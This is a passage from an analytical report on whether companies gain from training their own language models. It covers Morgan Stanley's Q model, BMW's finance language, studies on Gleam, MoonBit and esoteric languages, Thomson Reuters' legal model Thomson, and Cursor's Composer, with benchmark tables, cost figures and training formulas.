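Supervised fine-tuning on the other 542 problems helped far more. The training examples included writing Q from a description and translating between Q and Python. In trials, the 7-billion-weight model solved 37.5% of the test problems when fine-tuned after continued pre-training and 46.3% when fine-tuned without it. (The trials probably allowed several attempts at each problem, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table below.) The researchers suggest that pre-training may have hurt because the test problems call for Q that looks like Python, unlike the Q people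 usually write. Informally, they found that models with only the pre-training often gave better answers to general questions about Q.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted problems and earned a score for the share of test cases they passed. Some versions added a bonus for passing all of them. Reinforcement learning improved every model except the smallest, which got worse, and the two largest gained the most.

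The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved on the first try. Claude Opus 4, the best frontier model in the researchers' main comparison, averaged about 29.5%. The scores after training are calculated from the gaps the researchers report between their models and Claude Opus 4.

| Weights in the model | Before training | After all three stages | Gap to Claude Opus 4, in points |
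|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 6.6 | about 59 | +29.5 |
| 14 billion | 0.7 | about 39 | +9.0 |
| 7 billion | 0 | about 31 | +1.7 |
| 3 billion | 0 | about 16 | −13.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 0 | about 0 | −29.2 |

The researchers also write that even their smallest model beat GPT-4.1, which solved 2.9%, but this claim does not fit the last row. The larger models are more impressive. One that anyone can download went from 7% to 59%, twice the score of Opus 4, and each stage could run on a single machine with eight processors.

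First tries are a hard standard for a general model in a rare language, though. The team also gave the frontier models four tries at each problem, with feedback after each failure, a short guide to Q and some example programs. With this help, Opus 4 solved 66.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.4%, but GPT-4.1 solved only 2.9%. Judging by the reported gaps, the trained 32-billion-weight model solved roughly 70% in four tries without the guide, examples or feedback. So even in 2025, a company that chose the right model could have got about as far with that help as Morgan Stanley did with training.

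Neither result reveals much about everyday work in Q, which is mostly database queries. The researchers acknowledge this and offer the project as a blueprint for training on other specialised tasks.

### Ericsson's old code

Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral had customised Codestral, its coding model, to translate Ericsson's older code into a modern language. The old code uses an internal language that, by her account, no off-the-shelf model had been trained on. Translating it by hand took a year, and each engineer needed six months of preparation. She described the new process as "more scalable and faster".

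Ericsson announced the partnership in February 2026 and called itself a design partner for Mistral's customisation platform. On a customer page that May, Mistral (2026) still listed translating old code under "initial work". Neither Salamanca nor the customer page reports how much of the translated code worked, how much time Ericsson saved, or how well a general model translated the same code.

A general model might do fairly well at Ericsson's task, which is to translate out of a rare language, because models read rare languages much better than they write them. On Morgan Stanley's problems, Opus 4 translated 90.4% of the Q programs into Python correctly but only 30.9% of the Python programs into Q. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model, before Morgan Stanley trained it, scored 84.6% and 0.7%. Ericsson's code is probably harder to read than these short exercises, whose Python solutions the models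 may have seen before, but its example is still weaker evidence for training than it first appears.

Other companies have worked on the same problem with different methods. *Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code* (2026), from the financial software company SimCorp, describes translating APL, another terse language, into C#. The researchers compared direct translation with versions that added retrieved material, a plain-language description, or repeated correction. The added context and guidance significantly improved the results. Mistral's own *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes using agents to move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator, with numerical tests and human reviewers to check their output. Fortran is a public language, so the operator faced only part of Ericsson's problem, but the program had no test suite or central documentation.

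General models are also getting better at old public languages. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed its tests on COBOL, Fortran and other languages with little public code. Smith warns that translating the code isn't enough, because the new program must also preserve the business rules and the exact arithmetic.

Morgan Stanley fine-tuned a tool called DevGen.AI on its own codebase, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026). The tool turns old code in languages such as COBOL into plain-English specifications, which programmers use to rewrite the software. It has reviewed over 9 million lines of code and saved an estimated 280,000 hours. That estimate covers the whole tool, so it does not show how much of the saving came from fine-tuning.

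### Experiments with BMW's language and two new ones

BMW's finance division has a private language for describing its products in different national markets. One request, such as adding a loan product, can require matching changes in several files. BMW's experts helped write 774 training examples and 105 test examples for *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation* (Chand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the training examples to lightly fine-tune two open-weight coding models with about 7 billion weights each.

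The two models produced exactly the expected files in 17% and 45% of cases when the prompt included a summary of the language's rules and one worked example. After light fine-tuning, they did so in 63% and 66%. BMW's software accepted 18 of 20 sampled outputs from the better model, and the other two each needed a one-line correction. Four BMW developers rated the outputs highly, although one expected to save only 5–10% of the time on large markets.

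These results support training on a private language, but they weaken Salamanca's claim that light fine-tuning only gets a company to a proof of concept. A few hundred good examples were enough to produce a tool that all four developers said they would consider using daily. Chand and colleagues did not test a frontier model. They also did not feed the software's error messages back to their models for another attempt, though they suggest adding that step.

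In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) found that deeper training did better. They could not get private languages, so they used two public ones, Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that their models had been trained on almost no code in either. For continued pre-training, they collected 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit from public code and documentation, an amount a large company might well have in its own language.

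Continued pre-training works best on a base model, which does not follow instructions. The researchers got around this with simple arithmetic on the weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{trained}} + (W_{\text{assistant}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

$W_{\text{base}}$ are the weights of the original base model, and $W_{\text{assistant}}$ are those of the version that its developer had already turned into an assistant. The difference between them captures roughly what the model gained from post-training. The researchers added that difference to $W_{\text{trained}}$, the base model's weights after continued pre-training on the new language. This takes almost no compute, and a company doesn't have to repeat the post-training.

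The table gives the percentage of hard problems that Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion weights, solved on the first try.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Retrieval from the documentation | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Light fine-tuning | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Continued pre-training | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Continued pre-training plus the assistant's weights | 26.1 | 32.6 |

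This is the best evidence for Mistral's view of programming languages. Retrieval barely helped with Gleam, as with C3 AI's Type System, and continued pre-training did several times better than light fine-tuning. A version with 8 billion weights, trained the same way, scored 22.3 on Gleam and beat a general model four times its size, even when the larger model was lightly fine-tuned. The trained models were still far from fluent in Gleam. By comparison, the untrained assistant solved 70.6% of the same problems in Python.

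However, none of the models could run the code they wrote. Before training, most failures in Gleam were syntax errors, which break the language's grammar. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, detects these errors and usually shows where they are. A model that could read the compiler's messages and try again might have fixed many of them. The strongest general models in the study, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also long out of date.

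### Agents that can run the code

Two studies from the research group Lossfunk show how much difference that can make, using "esoteric" languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck, for instance, has just eight commands, and Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The 80 problems were ordinary exercises such as sorting numbers, and the best models solved all of them in Python.

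*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on esoteric programming languages, with each language's full documentation in the prompt. No model solved more than 11% of the problems in any language, even when it could see the results of running its program and revise the code up to five times. GPT-5.4 solved at most 6% in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace.

A second study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested models as coding agents that could save files, run code any number of times, and reuse earlier work on later problems. GPT-5.4 now solved 98.8% of the problems in Brainfuck and all of them in Whitespace. The table shows averages over four languages.

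| Coding agent | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 11.3 |

In the two hardest languages, the best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. This let them keep track of the code's structure in a language they could use well. When the researchers banned this in Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

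A written description of the method didn't help Sonnet 4.6, a weaker agent, which still solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. It solved 64 when given a small library of Python helper code, taken mainly from Opus 4.6's work and containing no solutions. A company could try the same with its own language by having its engineers or a stronger model write tools that the agent uses to generate correct code. It would still have to choose a capable model for the agent, since Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 problems to 7.

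Esoteric languages are small, and the exercises were short. A company's language may come with thousands of functions and years of conventions, which an agent cannot work out by running a few programs. Results for Q are closer to real work. In August 2025, KX, the company behind Q, published *Q Evaluation Harness*, a test based on a well-known set of Python problems. Morgan Stanley's trained model scored 45.1% on the first try, barely ahead of the general model Grok 4 at 43.4%. With ten tries, Grok 4 led by 74.3% to 62.6%. The large advantage that Morgan Stanley's researchers found on their own problems did not carry over to KX's test.

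KX has since tested coding agents. Rich's *How Coding Agents and Frontier Models Reshaped What's Possible in q* reports that frontier models solved roughly 50% of the company's problems when they had to answer immediately, and more than 80% when they worked as agents that could run their code. Written guidance on common mistakes raised the agents' score to about 85%. Among newer models, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.1% with the guidance, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.6% without it.

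These agents had no custom training in Q. But KX has an interest in showing that AI can write its language, and newer models may have seen the test problems, which have been public since 2025. The best models solve only about 80% of a harder internal test. On real projects, KX's engineers found that agents wrote good code and even better tests, but could not design a component to coordinate queries across several processes. KX's ranking includes Morgan Stanley's model only without an agent's tools, so it does not show what a newer open-weight model could do with both custom training and those tools.

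### How much of C3 AI's gap remains

On KX's test, agents and newer models closed most of the gap that existed in 2025. If the same happened on C3 AI's test, a frontier model from late 2026 would score well above 60%. The gain might be smaller than on Q, however. Rich suspects that skill in Q is becoming native to the newest models, which could mean that they saw more Q in training. Models would not learn C3 AI's Type System that way if it stays out of public text. Running code and reading the errors should still help with any language that has a working compiler and good tests.

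Speed is a better argument for Narwhal. Two minutes is a long wait for a programmer who wants the next few lines of code, though it hardly matters in a migration that would otherwise take a year. Agents also use more tokens with every attempt. A trained model that usually gets the code right the first time would save much of that time and money, even if it were no more accurate than an agent that had made several attempts.

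Some companies also cannot send their code to a frontier model. VentureBeat describes hedge funds that keep their trading languages on their own computers, away from cloud AI services. Such a fund has to use a model it can run itself, and the only open-weight model in the Lossfunk agent test came last. Stronger open-weight models will narrow the gap. Until then, a fund with a secret language and plenty of code in it has more to gain from training than a company that can rent the best agent.

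## Thomson Reuters: a legal model built on an open one

Thomson Reuters sells research databases and software to lawyers, tax advisers and accountants. Its news agency makes up less than 10% of the business, according to Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). The company owns a huge private collection of specialist text and already rented frontier models for its products, so it could compare training its own model with renting one on its own work.

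On 24 August 2026, Thomson Reuters launched Thomson, a language model it had trained in-house. In the announcement, Thomson Reuters (2026) called it a frontier model that cost a fraction of what comparable models cost to train and run. *Thomson*, the technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), describes each stage of the training, with computing times, failed alternatives and test scores. The company trained two versions. The larger started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the smaller from Qwen3.6-35B. The figures below are for the larger version unless stated otherwise.

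### Why LoRA was not enough

Thomson Reuters first tried the easier options of commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning, Lorica reports. The models got better at the tasks the company trained them for and worse at others.

Accuracy was one of several motives. Chen and colleagues present the project as a way for an organisation to own its model, choose the model's values, keep control of its data and limit its running costs. A rented model might not offer all of these benefits, even if it matched Thomson on every test.

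The researchers expected forgetting at every stage, so they assembled a set of quick tests called CapTrack. It covers abilities such as reasoning, coding, writing and following instructions. It uses only 10–15% of the questions in the original tests, so the researchers could run it repeatedly. For the final evaluation they used fuller tests, some of them new.

### Snowdon: changing the values of the base model

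In the first stage, Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London changed how Qwen answers questions about politically contested subjects. They wanted its answers to follow a published set of principles, the Public AI Constitution, instead of the values it had learned from Alibaba. They named the resulting model Snowdon.

They began by editing the weights directly. They gave the model one set of prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour and another set that did not, and recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, $v$, associated with the behaviour. They then changed selected tables of weights:

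$$W_{\text{new}} = W + b\,(v^\top W), \qquad v^\top b = -\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the table's output along $v$ that the edit removes. The usual choice is $b = -\lambda v$, but many other values of $b$ remove the same share. The researchers estimated which parts of the output affect the model's answers most, and chose $b$ so that the edit mainly changed the other parts. For the same drop in unwanted behaviour, their edit disturbed the model's other answers 51–80% less than the usual one. They then applied direct preference optimisation, the preference training that Forge also offers, and looked for settings that preserved the model's general ability.

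In their own tests, the model's score for following the new principles rose by about 75 points out of 100. Its general ability stayed within a point of where it started, and the share of unsafe requests it refused fell by only 0.8 points.

The final tests showed much more damage than the earlier checks. Snowdon scored 78.4 for legal research with search tools, compared with 87.3 for the original Qwen. On a benchmark for legal agents from the software company Harvey, it scored 56.3, compared with 70.6. It passed 78.8% of a large set of safety tests, down from 95.9%. The earlier checks measured knowledge, reasoning and comprehension with the model's reasoning mode switched off, so they probably missed damage that appears only in longer work. A company that tests for forgetting with short questions could miss the same kind of damage. Thomson Reuters needed the later stages to repair most of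 it.

### Training on 200 billion tokens

The researchers then continued pre-training the model on 200 billion tokens. They selected these from a pool of more than 19 trillion with DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. About a third of the selection was Thomson Reuters' own material, such as case law, contracts, regulatory filings and news. Another third was synthetic text based on those documents. The rest was general text, mathematics, code and material in several languages, which the team included to limit how much the model forgot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* that the company has so far used less than 10% of its content.

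Continued pre-training can damage the abilities that a model gained when it became an assistant. Giagnorio and colleagues avoided this by training a base model instead, but Chen and colleagues trained the assistant itself. Much of their synthetic text took the form of questions and tasks, so it looked more like what the model would see in use. After training, they averaged the new weights with the old ones:

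$$W_{\text{merged}} = m\,W_{\text{trained}} + (1-m)\,W_{\text{before}}$$

If $m$ is 0.3, for example, the merged model keeps 30% of the change that training made to each weight.

They also tried training more gently, with LoRA, smaller training steps and shorter runs. Each method reduced forgetting but reduced learning about as much. After the same post-training, none of these models did better in law or in general ability than a model that had skipped continued pre-training. Training hard and then merging in only a small part of the result produced a model that beat the one without continued pre-training on both legal and general tests.

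This is evidence about how extensive training needs to be. A company that saw no benefit from a short, careful round of continued pre-training might conclude that its documents couldn't help the model, when the problem was the training method.

### Preference training and practice with research tools

Chen and colleagues skipped a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because they found that it quickly damaged other abilities, even when the examples covered many subjects. They used two rounds of preference training instead.

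Many of the answer pairs came from the company's documents. A model picked out passages substantial enough for a difficult question, then wrote a question that made sense without the passage. The model in training had to answer without seeing the passage. Another model, which could read it, gave hints one at a time, such as a point the answer had missed or an error in its reasoning. A judge then compared several answers with the passage and chose a better and a worse one. Legal editors had written the passages years earlier, so the company had expert answer keys without paying for new ones.

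The researchers added pairs on mathematics, science, safety and foreign languages to protect the model's other abilities. They searched for the best mixture by training a smaller model on many candidates. The mixture that worked best on the smaller model did worse on the large model than one chosen by hand, so they had to continue the search at full size. After the first round, the model had improved by 9.1% in languages other than English and 5.1% in reasoning, but had worsened by 3.3% in writing and 2.9% in coding.

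The second round dealt with research, where models with search tools sometimes answered from memory and made up their sources. A typical report of this kind cited seven web addresses, all invented. The researchers took the point in a task where the model should have searched and paired an answer written from memory with a response that called the search tool. The model learned from these pairs to prefer searching.

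Reinforcement learning also had two stages. In the first, the model practised single steps, such as drafting a document, summarising a search result or writing a report from evidence already collected. This stage also included general reasoning and instruction-following tasks. In the second, the model carried out whole research jobs of up to an hour each, searching the company's databases, reading long documents and writing a report with citations.

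One of the rewards shows how a company can score work that has no single right answer. Judge models split a report into separate claims and checked each against the sources cited in its paragraph. A claim scored 1 if it was supported, 0.5 if it was partly supported, 0.1 if it had no citation, 0.05 if its citation was irrelevant, and 0 if its source contradicted it. The reward was the average over all claims. During the first stage, the share of the small model's claims supported by their citations rose from 47% to 65%, while the share without citations fell from 13% to about 1%. The share contradicted by their sources hardly changed.

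Chen and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning caused the least forgetting of all their methods, as long as they were careful with the examples and scoring.

### Results against the base model

The table gives scores out of 100, and higher is better. GLM-5.2 is a general open-weight model from June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score of the models tested.

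| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Snowdon | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Law, average of ten scores | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Legal research with tools | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Harvey's legal agent benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Tax, average of two scores | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
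| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 82.8 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 50.4 | 78.2 |

Thomson scored higher than its base model in all ten legal categories, which is unlikely to be chance. The average rose by about five points, with gains ranging from 1.6 points in legal research to 15.1 on Harvey's benchmark.

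The overall rise of 5.5 points is less informative. It averages 24 scores equally, and political neutrality alone accounts for about a third of it. Another sixth comes from long documents, where a testing error may have lowered the base Qwen model's score. Snowdon scored 21.6 points higher than its base there, although nothing in the Snowdon stage taught the model to read long documents, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8. Without those two scores, the overall gain is about 2.9 points.

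Legal research is closest to what the company sells, and the untrained Qwen was already strong at it when given the company's tools. Training raised the reports' completeness score from 0.82 to 0.87 out of 1, but the score for claims backed by citations fell from 0.85 to 0.83. In tax and journalism, completeness rose more and citation support also fell slightly. Chen and colleagues emphasise how much both measures improved over Snowdon, but that comparison is flattering because Snowdon's scores had dropped so far.

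The small model did better on supported claims, where it raised its base model's score from 0.84 to 0.87 in law and from 0.68 to 0.89 in tax. One possible reason is the claim-checking reward for whole research jobs, which the researchers list only in the small model's training.

Forgetting was mild compared with the smaller projects. Thinking Machines' model lost 40 points in following instructions when its developers first trained it on company documents, whereas Thomson gained almost six. Excluding long-document tests, Thomson's average on general tests was 76.0 before training and 76.9 after. The clearest loss was in coding, and most of it occurred at the Snowdon stage. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model works through a computer's command line, Qwen scored 54.0 and Snowdon 47.7, and legal training then raised the score only slightly, to 48.3 for Thomson.

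The fall in robustness is more worrying for a legal product. The score combines two tests. One checks whether the model detects that a legal question is missing essential facts, such as the jurisdiction. Thomson's score on this test rose from 52.7 to 57.9. In the other, a user tells the model to rely on a precedent that a later court has overruled. If the robustness score is a simple average of the two, Thomson's result on overruled precedents fell from about 81 to 63, while Opus 4.8 scored about 99. A lawyer would not expect extra legal training to make these mistakes more common, though software that looks up whether a case is still good law could catch many of them.

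### Results against frontier models

In law, Thomson and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same, 78.4 and 78.3. When both models used the same research tools, Opus 4.8 led 90.8 to 88.9. That test had only 53 questions, so the order could easily change with different questions.

The two models tied on average, but their scores differed on individual tests. Opus 4.8 did better on examinations, scoring 94.7 to Thomson's 90.8 on the American bar exam and 93.9 to 82.9 on a set of mainly Swiss law-school questions. Thomson did better on everyday questions written by the company's experts, scoring 89.2 to 85.4. The same project also produced questions of this kind, with similar scoring criteria, for training Thomson, which gave it preparation for that test that Opus 4.8 lacked.

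These results show that a company can bring an open-weight model up to about the level of Opus 4.8 on legal questions and then run it itself. Chen and colleagues think Opus 4.8 is probably much larger than Thomson, so matching it is an achievement. But the results don't show that Thomson Reuters needed its own model to get good legal answers, because it could have got about the same quality by connecting Opus 4.8 to its databases.

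The achievement looks less durable next to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, which came out after the Qwen model that Thomson Reuters started from. With no training from Thomson Reuters, it scored 78.1 in law and 89.0 in legal research. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was worth up to seven months of progress at the richest AI companies. They present this as a success, and it is one for the money spent, but it also means that a company willing to wait could have had most of the improvement for free. The finance models in BizFinBench.v2 similarly lost their lead to newer general models.

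Thomson Reuters can respond by applying its methods to a newer base model. The researchers went from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to finished models in three months, and they expect the next round to be faster. If training GLM-5.2 also added five points in law, the resulting model would be clearly ahead of Opus 4.8 on these tests. Nobody has shown that training would add that much, and a stronger base model may gain less from it.

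The comparison also has no scores for Claude Fable 5, the strongest general model in Samaya's finance test, or for the stronger models that have come out since August.

Another experiment compared training with using more computation for each answer. The researchers had the original Qwen write three answers to each question and then combine them into one. This raised its average on four groups of tests by 6.1 points to 71.2, while Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. Chen and colleagues see this as an argument for training, because the combined answer costs about four times as much to produce. That is a good argument for a company with millions of questions, but if a company has only a few thousand, running an existing model four times per question would be far cheaper than building a new one.

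Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, ran three of the evaluations independently. Thomson scored 73.4 on legal research, 44.0 on tax and 39.0 on financial analysis when it gave a single answer, and three to nine points higher when it combined several answers. These scores are a useful outside check on Thomson's performance, but the researchers do not list Qwen's scores for comparison, so the results don't show how much of that performance came from training.

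### What the company's own data contributed

Mistral's argument depends on private data, so it matters whether Thomson improved because of the company's documents or because its developers were good at post-training. Chen and colleagues' experiments only partly separate these two causes.

The best evidence that the private documents helped is the comparison between models with and without continued pre-training. Both had the same post-training, and the model with strong continued pre-training and careful merging did better. But a third of the training mixture was general text that DatologyAI had carefully selected. In separate trials on small models, replacing ordinary public text with this selection improved coding by 5.4 points. The comparison therefore shows only that the mixture as a whole helped. To isolate the effect of the private documents, the researchers would have needed to train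 another version on the same amount of public legal text, such as published judgments and statutes.

Post-training also used private material, both in the pairs made from company documents and in the questions and marking criteria that experts wrote. The documents therefore contributed to the model through post-training as well as continued pre-training.

The results suggest that reinforcement learning helped more than training on the 200 billion tokens. On Stanford's LegalBench, a set of 162 short legal reasoning tasks, Qwen scored 78.8, Snowdon 82.8 and Thomson 82.3, so the whole gain came before training on those tokens began. On Harvey's benchmark, where the model works as an agent, the later stages added 29 points to Snowdon's score. Reinforcement learning probably accounted for much of that gain, since it gave the model practice at long jobs with documents and tools. However, some of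 the 29 points only made up for a drop at the Snowdon stage, and the researchers do not report Harvey scores after each later stage.

Private data had a clearer effect when the model could search it while answering. In a blind study, 35 legal editors wrote 3,035 requests like those they would make at work and chose between answers from Thomson and one of five commercial models. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the others could search the web. On legal requests, the editors preferred Thomson 54–64% of the time and the other model 26–33%, depending on which model it was compared with. They found Thomson's answers more complete and more useful, but about equally sound in law.

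Chen and colleagues make clear that the study compares complete products. To estimate how much the legal tools mattered, they compared Thomson with a version that could search only the news. The editors preferred the full version on 57% of legal requests and the reduced one on 24%. The two versions had the same trained weights, yet this gap was about as large as Thomson's advantage over the commercial models. Some of the gap between the versions may come from the full version's detailed instructions. On general requests, the editors slightly preferred the reduced version.

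Most of what lawyers liked about Thomson may therefore come from the databases behind it. With the same tools, Opus 4.8 produced slightly better legal research than Thomson, so the editors might well have liked its work too. The researchers did not include that comparison in the blind study.

### Why the model cost both $450,000 and $40 million

Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. That is about a sixth of the estimate for BloombergGPT, even though the Thomson Reuters model has nearly eight times as many weights. Thomson Reuters could spend so little because Alibaba had already paid for the original pre-training.

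The run took about three weeks on Nvidia B200 processors. The figures in the table are calculated from the times and processor counts in the technical report.

| Stage | Processors | Time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 days | 36,300 |
| Preference training, both rounds | 64 | 16 hours | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, both stages | 240–256 | 8.4 days | 50,500 |

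Reinforcement learning took more than half of the computing because the model had to carry out long research tasks, which other models then had to grade. The Snowdon stage added only about 210 processor-hours.

The whole project cost about $40 million, nearly 90 times as much. According to Lorica, that covers about two years of work, including staff, experiments, and payments to experts and outside partners. Chen and colleagues say most of it went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse.

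Salaries probably explain much of the difference. If each of the roughly 30 people in the core team cost the company $400,000 a year, two years of their work would cost $24 million. Some of the team joined when Thomson Reuters bought Safe Sign, a start-up, in 2024.

The cost of the final run also excludes the failed attempts. Before that run, the researchers tested four learning rates and four amounts of text for continued pre-training, merged the results in different proportions, and put them through post-training. They tried 201 different weight edits while developing the Snowdon method. Experts wrote or checked more than 11,000 test items, because public tests did not cover much of lawyers' work. The team also estimates that storing copies of files close to the processors saved over $1.4 million in transfer charges in about six months, three times the cost of the final run.

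Some of what the project needed is hard to buy at any price. Thomson Reuters employs more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, and Lorica also points to its decades of carefully labelled documents and its existing search products. Other companies would have to create these or do without them.

A company planning something similar should therefore budget first for a project like the $40 million one. Later models will cost closer to $450,000 only if the company keeps the team, tests and software from the first. The first project may cost less than $40 million, since Chen and colleagues have published their methods and the smaller Thomson took only 35,000 processor-hours. That model scored 2.5 points higher than its base model in law and 2.9 points higher overall.

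### How Thomson Reuters uses the model

Thomson Reuters uses Thomson in CoCounsel, its AI assistant for lawyers and other professionals. In October 2026, two months after the launch, Hron told Lorica that Thomson handled about 5 to 10% of CoCounsel's model work. The rest went to Claude, OpenAI and Gemini models and to some smaller ones.

Thomson is mainly used to review documents in bulk, such as the thousands of contracts that lawyers check before one company buys another. This is a sensible place to start because the contracts are in the prompt, so the model does not have to rely on its training for their contents. There are also so many contracts that a small saving on each one adds up. The next cases concern when such savings cover the cost of training.

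The choice is easier to justify on cost than on test scores. Thomson narrowly beat Opus 4.8 at answering questions from supplied legal documents, 79.7 to 78.9, but trailed it on understanding contracts, 71.0 to 74.4. On a test of finding drafting errors in contracts, Thomson scored 56.3, up from its base model's 40.9 but below Opus 4.8 at 61.7 and GPT-5.4 at 65.4. Chen and colleagues argue that Thomson offers close to the best available quality for its price on legal agent tasks, but their chart uses Alibaba's public prices for running Qwen, not what Thomson Reuters actually pays.

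Lorica concludes that a custom model can be worthwhile without replacing commercial ones if it takes over work where volume is high or specialised knowledge matters. Thomson Reuters seems to agree, since it still sends at least 90% of CoCounsel's work to other models. Thomson's share may grow as the company trains new versions. The researchers plan to use more of the company's documents, recover the lost coding ability, and replace the outside models that judge Thomson's answers with earlier versions of Thomson.

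## Cursor, Harvey and Reddit: specialised models for high-volume work

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Harvey sells AI software to lawyers, and Reddit runs a discussion site and has to moderate what its users post. All three have trained models for their own work. General models already contain a great deal of knowledge about programming and law, so Cursor and Harvey had more to gain from doing a huge amount of work faster or more cheaply than from adding knowledge, while Reddit's reasons were more mixed.

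### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor lets its customers choose between its own model, Composer, and models from other developers. Some of those developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also sell coding agents that compete with Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* points out that this leaves Cursor with little freedom to set its prices.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Cursor built the version released that March. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so running it takes far less computation than its size suggests. Cursor chose it after testing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their knowledge of programming, and how well they kept track of changing information. It also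 considered how efficiently each model would run.

The team then continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It spent most of the computing on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then used sequences of 256,000 in a shorter phase so that the model could handle more of a customer's code at once. To test whether this stage was worthwhile, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of the same training, then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The better a version was at predicting code before reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterwards. Morgan Stanley's researchers had found the opposite in their trial with Q, but they had very little text.

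Cursor also trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together, which takes less time than producing the tokens one by one.

For reinforcement learning, the model practised in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the finished product for reading and editing files, searching code and running commands. The score rewarded code that was correct, concise and well engineered, and penalised habits that would annoy a programmer, such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. The team had to watch for new bad habits during training. At one point, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in its code comments.

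One penalty discouraged wasted effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ measures the effort the model spends, including its tokens and tool calls, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. If $k$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while going from 96 units to 99 adds only 0.3. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly but puts little pressure on it to abandon hard ones.

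### Composer's scores and prices

Cursor's main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' work. The typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and its instructions are shorter and vaguer. The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and two frontier models of the time. The scores come from the technical report, Composer's price from VentureBeat, and the other prices from The Decoder.

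| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 | – |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | $0.50 / $2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 | $5.00 / $25.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 | $2.50 / $15.00 |

Composer 2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at a tenth of the price per token. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, was already cheap to run because it used few weights per token, and training made it good enough to replace a more expensive model. The price also reflects Cursor's commercial decisions. In February, Cursor charged seven times as much for Composer 1.5.

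The rise from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench is good evidence that training helped, because the base model had the same tools. The benefit of training is less certain on public tests. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would reduce Composer's gain there to less than a point. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI reports 75.1 for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reports 65.4 for Opus 4.6, both higher than Composer 2's score. Developers get their best scores in software they have designed for their own models. Composer's training seems to have mainly taught it to work well inside Cursor, where Cursor needs it.

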